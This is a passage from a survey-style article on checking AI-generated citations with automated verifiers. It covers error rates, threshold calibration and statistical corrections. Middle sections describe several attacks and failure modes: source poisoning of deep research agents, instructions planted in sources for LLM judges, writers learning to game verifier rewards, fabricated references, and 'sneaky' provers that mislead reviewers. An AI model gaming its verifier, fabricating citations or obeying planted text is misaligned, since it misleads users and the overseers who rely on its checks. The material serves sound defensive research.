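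A second search is more promising when it supplies a specific missing fact. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 judge each answer to medical exam questions as true, false or unknown. Whenever it chose "unknown", a program looked up the relevant terms in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and GPT-5.5 judged all the answers again. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 91.1% to 93.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Judging exam answers is a different task from checking a citation, but a citation checker could do something similar by fetching more of the cited document when the verifier abstains. That would help if the first extract was too short, but not if the verifier had misread the right passage.

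### When the evidence points both ways

Sometimes the verifier has plenty of evidence, but some of it supports the claim and some contradicts it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether models would give a "conflicting" verdict in such cases. The main test used 150 AVeriTeC claims that the dataset's annotators had labelled as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Each model received the annotators' evidence directly, so a failed search could not explain a wrong verdict.

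One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence contradicts this for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu calls it *cherry-pick override* when a model picks one side like this although "conflicting" is available. Four newer models did so on between 21% and 48% of the claims:

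| Verifier | Picked a side on conflicting evidence | Accepted or rejected claims with too little evidence | Judged one-sided evidence correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 79% |

The middle column covers only 35 claims, so the differences in it are uncertain. The instructions also pushed the models towards "conflicting" by listing conditions for using it and giving three examples. When Xu gave only a short definition of each verdict, the models picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims.

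Xu then asked each model, in a new conversation, whether the evidence contained material on both sides, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier picked only one, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. They rarely reported two sides when the evidence was one-sided and their verdict had been correct. So these two models could often identify a conflict that their verdicts did not reflect. The other two models often failed to report a conflict even where their own verdict had been "conflicting", so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

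Asking for the evidence on each side before the verdict helped three of the four models, but it sometimes increased other errors. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 18.0% of the conflicting claims, down from 29.3%, but it wrongly reported a conflict on 20% of one-sided claims, up from 9%. Showing a reviewer the passages on each side may be more useful than relying on the model's verdict.

These rates depend on the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable for conflicting evidence. When two reviewers independently judged 20 of the claims, one would have kept the "conflicting" verdict for three and the other for two, and they did not choose any of the same claims. The face-mask case is easy to dispute, since a reader could take the claim to be about people in general and call it refuted. Still, Xu was right that more searching doesn't help when a model already has the evidence for both sides and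 ignores one of them.

### Evidence that the writer left out

A verifier that reads only the source the writer chose cannot detect what the writer left out. In the Tarnshire example, a writer might cite the health department's report, which gives the 90% figure, and omit the household survey that found 74%. The correct verdict on that citation is "supported". The verifier would receive the same claim and report if the survey did not exist, so even a perfect verifier could not detect the omission. It would also have no basis for a "conflicting" verdict, because nothing in its input conflicts.

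Finding the survey requires a search independent of the writer's choice of sources. The search's wording also matters, because searching for "reached 90% of children" may favour pages that repeat the claim. Saeed and Razniewski searched using only the name of each article's subject, so that the article's claims could not influence the results.

Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, looked for opposing evidence more directly. Their program searched Wikipedia, PubMed and Google for each claim and its negation, then gave the results to five language models. With Google, adding the negated claim improved accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. Results with Wikipedia and PubMed were more mixed.

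Their method of negating claims may have limited the gain. For example, their program turned "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into "A surplus of vitamin B12 decreases homocysteine". Both statements could be true, so evidence for the second doesn't count against the first. A better search would look for studies in which a deficiency had no effect. Their method for removing duplicates, as defined, also discards any sentence that both searches found, which could include some of the most relevant evidence.

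Adding more sources did not always help either. Compared with using Google alone, pooling all three sources raised Llama 405B's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 44.4% to 57.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of all five models on LIAR, a collection of political statements, by 9 to 12 points.

An independent search also makes the verifier's task harder. If it finds the Tarnshire survey, someone has to decide whether the survey covered the same children and the same year, and which figure is more reliable. The search may also return irrelevant pages or pages planted to mislead the verifier. Finding no counter-evidence doesn't prove that none exists.

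Because of these drawbacks, it makes sense to search independently only for the claims that a report's conclusions depend on. The check should report the search results separately from the verdict on the citation. For the Tarnshire claim, the output could show that the cited source supports the figure and that a household survey gives a lower one, with both passages attached. If the check gave a single verdict instead, "unsupported" would be wrong about the citation and "supported" would leave out the survey.

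## Misleading inputs and writers trained to pass

The error rates reported so far are averages over a fixed set of citations. They say little about how a verifier will do against a person, or a training process, that looks for its mistakes. If a share $w_k$ of the bad citations are of kind $k$, and the verifier accepts a fraction $a_k$ of that kind, its false acceptance rate is

$$\text{FAR} = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

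The designers of a test set the weights $w_k$, but an adversary can choose different ones and does best by using only the kind of error with the highest acceptance rate $a_k$. In Verma's study of court opinions, models rarely accepted a citation to an unrelated case but often accepted a citation to the wrong page of the right case, so a test made up mostly of unrelated cases would have made the models look safe.

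Misleading material can reach a verifier in several ways, and a better verifier would help with some more than others:

| Problem | What is wrong | Would a perfect check of the cited source catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered claim | The claim no longer matches its source | Yes |
| Planted source | The source is false | No, because the source does support the claim |
| Text addressed to the verifier | The source contains instructions for the model reading it | Yes, if the verifier treats them only as text to be judged |
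| Writer trained to pass | The writer has learned which bad citations get through | Yes, but real verifiers make mistakes that a writer can learn |

### Altered claims

FEVER's organisers ran an early public contest on altered claims, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. Some teams built fact-checking systems, others wrote claims to defeat them, and the builders could then make repairs. To avoid rewarding teams for unfair claims, the organisers weighted each team's set by the share $c_a$ of its claims that were valid. If $f(s,a)$ is system $s$'s score on the claims from team $a$, then

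$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_a c_a f(s,a)}{\sum_a c_a}$$

The best system scored 68.5% on the ordinary test and 35.8% on the hostile claims. The most resilient system, at 37.3%, scored lower on the ordinary test than every other entry except the organisers' baseline. Only one team submitted a repaired system, and its resilience rose by 3.7 points after the team worked on kinds of claim it had devised itself. These systems used small models that are long out of date, so the reversal in the ranking is more informative today than the scores.

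Attacks have since multiplied faster than defences. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) counted 53 published attacks and found defences against only 13. Most of the experiments they surveyed used small classifiers from around 2019, but the language models covered, including Gemma 7B and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, also made more mistakes after minor edits such as typing errors. Liu and colleagues note that few researchers have tested whether people would notice the alterations, which matters if a human reviewer is supposed to catch the model's mistakes.

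Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, tested newer models. They took true claims from fact-checking sites, altered the numbers in six ways, and gave each verifier the original evidence. Some alterations replaced the number with a random value, some reversed its sign, and some hid it behind symbols. The researchers also gave Qwen3 8B, a small open model, extra training on different mixtures of claims:

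| Verifier | True claims accepted | Random values rejected | Reversed signs rejected | Hidden numbers rejected | All altered claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 90.1% | 39.2% | 17.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 92.1% | 53.9% | 19.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, no extra training | 86.4% | 87.0% | 27.3% | 8.9% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on unaltered claims | 95.8% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
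| Qwen3 8B, trained on unaltered claims and all six alterations | 93.2% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 100% | 97.7% |
| The same, but without hidden numbers in training | 93.6% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 13.4% | 79.1% |

Of the models in the table, the one trained only on unaltered claims accepted the most true claims, but it also accepted almost every altered one. It had probably learned to recognise a claim's subject and ignore the number. Training on altered claims fixed this, but the last row suggests that a verifier trained this way can still miss a kind of alteration it has never seen.

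The two commercial models did better than their averages suggest. They caught 86% to 93% of each of the four kinds of alteration that changed the value without reversing its sign, and most of their remaining errors were on claims whose number had been hidden. The test allowed only the verdicts "true" and "false", and a claim with its number missing is arguably neither. Some of these errors therefore reflect a convention that the trained models had learned and the others had not.

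### Planted sources

Unlike an altered claim, which conflicts with its source, a false claim agrees with a source planted to support it, so the verifier is correct to label the claim "supported". Most of the evidence on planted sources therefore concerns the deep research systems that read them.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents arguing for it. They put these documents into the search results of two open-source systems, each tested with three models. Without the documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% did, and adding up to four more raised the figure by less than seven percentage points. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

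The open-source systems adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of their reports when the documents looked like research papers, and in 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. The rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the system wrote its report, perhaps because by then it had no time left to find contrary evidence.

Zhu and colleagues then tried a defence much like a citation check. A second agent, running on the same model as the writer, checked one system's reports claim by claim and could search for evidence. Adoption fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 20–58%. The agent searched the same polluted collection, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them. Telling the writer to verify its evidence also helped, but for one model the two defences together worked worse than either alone.

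In a separate step, the researchers had tested the documents on five models and kept only those that all five judged misleading. The models' perfect score on the planted documents is therefore not a detection rate.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested a harder situation, in which the truth was scattered over several records and the false document stated its answer outright. In one task, the model had to identify the supplier with both a current safety certificate and a perfect delivery record in March. This required combining certificates with shipping logs, while a planted trade review named the wrong company. Adding one such document to each of 100 tasks cut the accuracy of four strong models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. It retrieved at least one truthful record every time, but it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and was much less likely to find a complete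 set of records.

The paper separates finding a refutation from using it. Let $r$ be the probability that the agent finds enough evidence to refute the false answer before it stops searching. Let $\delta_0$ be the probability that it gives the false answer without such evidence, and $\delta_1$ the probability that it does so despite having it. The overall probability of giving the false answer is

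$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

Suppose an agent needs $m$ successful searches to refute a false answer, gives up before each search with probability $s$, and accepts the false answer whenever it gives up. Even if it always uses a refutation once it has one, it will be wrong with probability $1-(1-s)^m$, which is 49% when $s = 0.2$ and $m = 3$. The paper does not estimate $s$ or $m$ for real models, but the formula shows how a model that reasons well can still be easy to mislead.

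GPT-5.4's results under different conditions support the same conclusion. In the run used for these comparisons, it answered 12 of the 100 tasks correctly with the false document present. A general instruction to verify raised that to 28. Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, depending on the version, though the researchers wrote them knowing what the trap was. When they gave the model all the truthful records directly, along with the false document, it answered 91 correctly. This is a reason to give a citation checker the underlying data as well as the summary the writer cited. The records in this test were invented and complete, so the benefit would probably be smaller with real sources.

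Someone can plant a source without controlling a reputable website. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that sites with user-written content supplied between 17% and 23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved for 176 questions, and 12.1% of the citations in commercial systems. Most of those pages may well be honest, but an outsider could add misleading content to these sites.

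### Text addressed to the verifier

A source can also contain text aimed at the model reading it, such as an instruction to give a particular verdict. A language model receives its instructions and the source as one sequence of text, so it may follow an instruction in the source instead of treating it as evidence. Zhu and colleagues excluded this kind of attack, and the false documents in *DRNOISE* contained no such instructions, so neither study measures this risk.

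The closest evidence is about models that judge other kinds of work. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 12 models with 15 attacks and 7 defences. The judges were widely vulnerable, and more so when rating translations than when assessing mathematics or logic. Changing only the template for a judge's instructions changed its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so two checkers that use the same model may differ greatly in how easily a source can manipulate them.

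The review rates two defences as most effective. One changes how the software splits the input into the small units a model processes, which disrupts some attacks but also makes the judge worse at ordinary work. The other uses a second model to look for attacks, which costs more. A citation check can also require a quotation from the source with every "supported" verdict and use software to confirm that the quotation appears there. An instruction in the input could still change the verdict, but a person reading the quotation might notice that it was unrelated to the claim.

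### When the verifier supplies the reward

Developers have already used verifiers to train writers. Leung and colleagues note that GopherCite's reward came from a model that judged whether each quotation supported the answer. In a simple version of such training, the process works like this:

1. The writer produces many cited claims.
2. The verifier accepts some and rejects the rest.
3. Training makes the writer more likely to produce citations like the accepted ones.
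4. The cycle repeats with the updated writer.

Step 3 treats all accepted citations the same, including those the verifier accepted by mistake. The writer therefore learns from false acceptances as well as correct ones, and this can happen without any intention to deceive.

Suppose that 80% of a writer's citations are supported, 18% contain plain errors, and 2% are a particular kind of near miss, such as a long official report on the right subject that never states the claim. The verifier passes 80% of the supported citations, 5% of the plain errors and all the near misses. In each round, the writer learns to reproduce the mixture of citations that passed. If $q_k$ is the initial share of kind $k$ and $a_k$ its pass rate, its share after $n$ rounds is

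$$q_k^{(n)} = \frac{q_k a_k^n}{\sum_j q_j a_j^n}$$

| Rounds of training | Supported | Plain errors | Near misses | Citations the verifier passes | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 66.9% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 95.7% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 79.6% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 92.9% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 81.4% | 100% |
| 10 | 81.1% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 83.8% | 100% |
| 20 | 31.6% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 93.7% | 100% |

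Training at first almost eliminates plain errors and raises the share of supported citations from 80% to nearly 96%. After that, the writer gets worse while its score keeps improving. The verifier never changes, but its false acceptance rate rises from 14.5% to 100% because the only bad citations left are ones it cannot detect.

In this example, near misses come to dominate because the verifier also rejects a fifth of the good citations. If it passed all the good citations, near misses would have no advantage and would settle at about 2.4%. A strict verifier can therefore be a poor source of rewards, even if it is a cautious choice for flagging citations. Real training is more complicated than this example, since developers often limit how far the writer can drift from its starting point, and the writer may not be able to control which kind of citation it produces.

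A writer that cannot find a supporting source faces a different choice. If leaving out the citation earns nothing and a page on the right subject passes half the time, attaching the page pays. A penalty for rejected citations would change that. If an accepted citation earns 1 and a rejected one costs $p$, a page that passes with probability $a$ is worth attaching only when

$$a > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

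With a penalty of 3, attaching any page that passes less than 75% of the time would lower the writer's expected reward. The penalty would also discourage good citations that the verifier often rejects.

Leung and colleagues warn that F1 hides the bias that training would reinforce. Pass-rate drift reveals an overall bias, but the example suggests also measuring the pass rate for each kind of bad citation. Leung and colleagues cite earlier work in which writers trained with weak judges improved by those judges' standards but not by stronger judges' standards, and other work in which a strong model improved under a weaker supervisor. The early and late rows of the table show how both can happen. To tell which stage training has reached, developers need new human labels for the writer's latest citations, because labels collected at the start cover a mix of citations that the writer no longer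 produces.

### Are fake citations a product of rewards?

If training rewards answers that look well sourced, it could also explain why models invent references. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, recording the predictions and planned analyses before querying any model.

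The main analysis used 12 openly available models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from three families. Each family had a *base* model, which has only learned to predict text, and three later versions with additional training. Each model answered 900 questions about American case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none. Each question came in four forms: plain, with a request for citations, with permission to admit uncertainty, and with a request for a longer answer.

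Asking for citations had the clearest effect, raising the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34.2% to 73.7% among the models with additional training. Asking only for a longer answer produced about 28 points less fabrication than asking for citations, so length doesn't explain the effect. In base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%, largely because these models seldom cited anything. These figures correct for citations that bibliographic databases wrongly confirmed. Under the original plan, fabrication in the trained models rose to 57.2%, which was 12.6 points higher than with the longer-answer prompt.

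Naboulsi also predicted that additional training would increase fabrication most for obscure sources, where the pressure to invent a reference is greatest. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but not significantly more than on questions with well-known sources. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the prediction failed again.

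A further experiment tested whether a careless reward would favour the trained models. A simple program scored answers on how many citations they had and whether the citations were plausible in form, without checking that they existed. It favoured the final version's answer over the base model's in 85.8% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure was 51.6%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The program was rewarding the number of citations, and a real reward model could easily do the same.

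Naboulsi's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". The study did not vary the reward during training, and models that have learned to follow instructions might invent references simply because someone asked for them. The case is also weakened because most of the rise in fabrication appeared after the first stage of additional training, in which a model imitates example answers and receives no reward. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of base models after that stage and 17 times after each of the later ones.

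The measurements also have limits. A language model with web search decided most of the doubtful cases, and partway through the run it became more likely to call citations fabricated. Only one person, Naboulsi, labelled the citations used to check that model's decisions. Of the three models added later, the one base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall in fabrication does not hold for all base models. The study included no leading commercial models. A more direct test would train one copy of a model with a reward for the number of citations and another copy with a reward for citations that exist and support their claims.

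### Training the verifier against a deceptive writer

*Prover-verifier games* are a proposed remedy for verifiers that a writer can learn to fool. OpenAI researchers tested one on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They trained three roles in repeated rounds:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
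- A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A "sneaky" prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

Each round gives the verifier new examples of solutions it wrongly accepted, errors that ordinary training would have left for the writer to exploit. During training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, so writing for a small verifier seems to have made the solutions easier for people to follow. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the game also produces a model that is good at misleading human reviewers.

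The method depends on knowing which solutions are correct. For school mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one. A citation game would need people to label new citations in every round, and the previous sections show how often labelers disagree. The verifier also learns only from the tricks that the sneaky prover finds, so other tricks may still work. Aarnes and Setty's verifier, for example, failed on hidden numbers when its training had left them out.

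### Errors that writer and verifier share

A verifier can miss a writer's errors because both models make the same mistakes, even when no one is trying to mislead it. For example, both may have learned the wrong approval date for a drug. The writer states that date and cites a page about the drug that gives no date, and the verifier accepts the claim because it matches what it learned. If a writer gets 10% of its claims wrong and the verifier misses 15% of those errors, 1.5% of all claims are undetected errors. If the verifier shares the writer's misconceptions and misses 60% of the errors, 6% of all claims are undetected errors. Testing the verifier on another writer's errors would not reveal this higher miss rate.

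Models from different developers make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The questions were general, so the study doesn't show how often models make the same errors when checking citations.

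Tests with altered numbers show a weakness that many models share. In *NumPert*, an earlier study by Aarnes and Setty (2025), none of eight models from five developers rejected more than 26% of the claims with hidden numbers under the basic instructions. All those models are now old, but in the 2026 study GPT-5.4 Pro still missed 83% of such claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 80%, so at least 63% got past both. Adding a checker from a second model family gives little protection against a shared weakness like this, and none against a planted source that both models accept.

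Using models from different families is more useful when they disagree. The six models that helped to label Leung and colleagues' citations came from three developers, and they disagreed about support in 115 cases. None matched the human reviewer's ruling in more than 67% of those cases, so disagreement is a good reason to show a citation to a person. Agreement is less informative because the models may all be making the same mistake.

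Software that applies fixed rules, such as looking up a reference in a database or checking that a quotation appears in the source, cannot be swayed by confident writing or by instructions hidden in a page. But it checks only whether the reference or quotation exists, and it can get that wrong. In Naboulsi's study, database lookups alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of 50 citations, mainly because databases are incomplete. Adding a model with web search raised agreement to 96%, although accepting every citation would have scored 88%. On a harder sample of 150, the combination scored 72%, compared with 55% for accepting everything. That sample included 20 citations that the lookup had marked as real, but only 12 of them were.

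A writer can also learn to pass fixed rules, for instance by citing real papers that don't support its claims. Developers can make this harder by keeping at least one verifier, preferably from a different model family, out of training. If the writer's score keeps rising with the training verifier but stalls or falls with the held-out one, the writer is probably learning to exploit the training verifier's mistakes. If both scores rise, the writer may be improving, or it may have found errors that the two verifiers share. Only people checking a sample of the accepted citations can tell which.

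## Setting the threshold for flagging a citation

Many verifiers give each citation a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the source supports the claim. Someone must choose a threshold, and the program flags every citation that scores at or below it. Raising the threshold catches more unsupported citations but also flags more supported ones. A verifier that returns only a verdict also has a threshold, but it is hidden in the model and its instructions.

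### Five verifiers, one set of answers

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*. They had four open models answer questions about the scientific literature, both on their own and inside two research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. Five verifiers then judged the citations in the same answers. The share of citations judged unsupported was as low as 3% with the most lenient verifier and between 14% and 18% with the strictest. Some of that range is because the agents' rates were a few points higher than those of the models alone, but the rate for the same answers still varied three- to sixfold depending on the verifier.

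Published rates for research agents therefore mean little unless readers know which verifier produced them. Other measurements that rely on automated judges have the same problem. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of classifying whether models' written reasoning was faithful gave rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases.

The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to flag. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences: AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations; DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier; and GPT-4o. Their published rates imply these counts:

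| Pair of verifiers | First verifier's flags | Second verifier's flags | Shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 |
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 | 53 | 9 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 | 53 | 11 |

Agreement on flagged citations, measured as twice the shared flags divided by the pair's total flags, is 0.27 to 0.30. The same measure for accepted citations is 0.90 to 0.96. Differences in strictness explain part of the disagreement, since DeBERTa-NLI flagged most of the sentences AttrScore-3B did and many others. They don't explain why AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o, which flagged similar numbers of sentences, mostly flagged different ones. Nobody had labelled these sentences by hand, so the comparison cannot show which verifier was right.

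For that, Goo and colleagues turned to 208 human-labelled claims from SciFact, the collection that Wadden and colleagues built:

| Verifier | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| OpenScholar's own citation judge | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| RAGAS, an evaluation tool | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 0.75 | 0.03 |

AttrScore-3B's figures may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers used the same claims to choose its instructions. On 802 other claims, it wrongly rejected 6% of the supported ones and accepted 52% of the unsupported ones.

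The three verifiers that give graded scores were about equally good at ranking citations. Each scored a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one 87% to 90% of the time. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from where each verifier sets its threshold. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore-3B because it takes little compute to run, and set their own threshold for it.

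### Recovering the true rate

Suppose that a report has 200 citations, of which 20 are unsupported. With the SciFact error rates, the expected results are:

| | AttrScore-3B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the 180 supported citations | 18.0 | 97.2 |
| Flags on the 20 unsupported citations | 10.8 | 18.4 |
| Total flags | 28.8 | 115.6 |
| Unsupported citations missed | 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Flag rate | 14.4% | 57.8% |

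Someone who took the flag rate as the error rate would report 14% with one verifier and 58% with the other, though the truth is 10%. Anyone who knows the verifier's error rates can correct for this. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unsupported citations, $r$ the false rejection rate and $a$ the false acceptance rate. The flag rate $f$ combines false alarms on good citations with correct flags on bad ones:

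$$f = r(1-\pi) + (1-a)\pi = r + (1-r-a)\pi$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f - r}{1 - r - a}$$

For AttrScore-3B, this is $(0.144 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10 - 0.46) = 0.044/0.44 = 10\%$. For GPT-4o, it is $(0.578 - 0.54)/(1 - 0.54 - 0.08) = 0.038/0.38 = 10\%$.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates. In one of the paper's examples, the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good answers, wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones, and accepts 30% of answers overall. Getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points then takes about 200 human-labelled answers. The correction estimates how many citations are bad but doesn't identify which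 ones.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the verifier makes errors on the new citations at the same rates as on the labelled ones. This assumption can fail badly, as Goo and colleagues' results show. GPT-4o flagged 6.7% of the 300 sentences from AI answers, but its false rejection rate on SciFact was 54%. Putting both numbers into the formula gives an error rate of −124%. The same calculation for AttrScore-3B, which flagged 4.3%, gives −13%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes, the estimate is negative whenever the flag rate is below the false rejection rate.

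A negative result is at least a clear warning. It also weakens one of Goo and colleagues' explanations, that most of the rise from 3% to 18% came from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. They cite DeBERTa-NLI's performance on SciFact, but a verifier that rejected 75% of good citations and 97% of bad ones would flag at least 75% of the sentences in any report, and DeBERTa-NLI flagged only 17.7%. The explanation may still be right, but the SciFact error rates clearly did not carry over.

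Smaller mismatches are more dangerous because the answer looks reasonable. In the 200-citation example, measuring GPT-4o's false rejection rate as 50% instead of 54% would change the formula's result from 10% to 19%. SciFact's test set has only 137 supported claims, so chance could easily produce an error of four points. The problem gets worse as the denominator, $1 - r - a$, approaches zero. At zero, the verifier flags good and bad citations equally often, so its flag rate contains no information about $\pi$.

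The correction's denominator can also differ depending on who wrote the text being judged. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using shared error rates for both models in that subject led to the confident conclusion that the worse model was better. Lee and colleagues are right that the correction still works when the proportion of good and bad answers changes, but only if the judge's error rate on each kind stays the same. Researchers often have to assume this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of peer-review comments, including pairs by two human reviewers, although its labelled sample contained no such pairs. It calls the assumption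 plausible but untested.

No correction can help if the check never flags anything, because the formula then becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a food-ordering agent with an automatic quality gate. The gate failed none of 100 conversations, though human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The judging model had often detected problems, but its scores weren't connected to the gate.

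A more direct approach is for people to label some of the citations that the verifier accepted. They can concentrate on doubtful ones, but the estimated miss rate then has to correct for that choice. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 89 ordinary claims and 11 that a second model had disputed. Disputed claims made up 11% of this sample but under 4% of the 300 claims it represented. Without weighting each group by its share of the 300, the estimated miss rate would have been about three times too high.

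### Guaranteeing a catch rate

Instead of estimating how many bad citations there are, an operator may want to promise that the check will catch most of them. *Split conformal prediction* is a way of choosing a threshold that does this, even with a mediocre verifier. It needs a set of citations that people have labelled unsupported and that nobody used to train or adjust the verifier. The procedure for catching a share $1-\alpha$ of unsupported citations is:

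1. Run the verifier on the $n$ unsupported citations and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Find the score at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. Use that score as the threshold, and flag every new citation at or below it.

With 99 unsupported citations and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$. If the 90th score is 0.42, the program flags every citation that scores 0.42 or less.

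This works because a new unsupported citation from the same pool as the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. Its score falls at or below the threshold in 90 of those places, so the chance of catching it is 90%. Ties can only raise that chance. The argument requires only *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new citations would not change the probabilities. Drawing all of them at random from the same pool would ensure this, whatever the scores mean and however they are distributed.

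Goo and colleagues tested the method on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. For each of 1,375 questions, they paired the answer once with a supporting passage and once with another passage from the same paper. On held-out pairs, thresholds set to catch 90%, 94% and 98% of the unsupported citations caught those percentages. The extra 1 in $n+1$ matters most when there are few labeled examples. With only 25 labeled unsupported citations and a target of 90%, the conformal threshold caught 92%, while an ordinary percentile caught 85%.

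The promise holds on average over many possible sets of labels, so the true catch rate from any one set can fall below the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the distribution of that rate once the threshold is fixed. With 99 labels and a 90% target, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), so the true rate would usually be between about 84% and 95%, and would be below 90% almost half the time. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 labels, which typically narrows the range to between 88% and 92%.

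A threshold that catches 90% of faulty citations overall can still miss every citation to the wrong page, if those are rare. Operators can set a separate threshold for each group of citations they can identify in advance, such as citations to court opinions, but each group then needs its own labeled examples.

A check that catches 90% of bad citations can still miss at least one in far more than 10% of reports. If a report has 20 bad citations and the check catches each independently with probability 0.9, the chance of catching all 20 is only 12%. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calibrates for whole documents instead. In tests on medical summaries, the target was at most a 15% chance that a summary would contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. The average across repeated tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%, depending on the type of document. A whole-document target is better where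 a single missed error could do serious harm.

### New subjects and new tricks

Exchangeability fails when the new errors are harder to detect than the old ones. The unsupported passages in QASA were easy for AttrScore-3B, which gave them an average score of 0.20. It gave the 71 unsupported claims from SciFact an average of 0.50. Goo and colleagues applied the QASA thresholds to those claims:

| Promised catch rate | Threshold | Share of SciFact's unsupported claims caught |
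|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 61% |

Raising the threshold to 0.83 restored the 90% catch rate on SciFact, but the program would then flag about 46% of the citations in the AI answers. At the original threshold, it flagged 3.3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6.1% of PaperQA2's.

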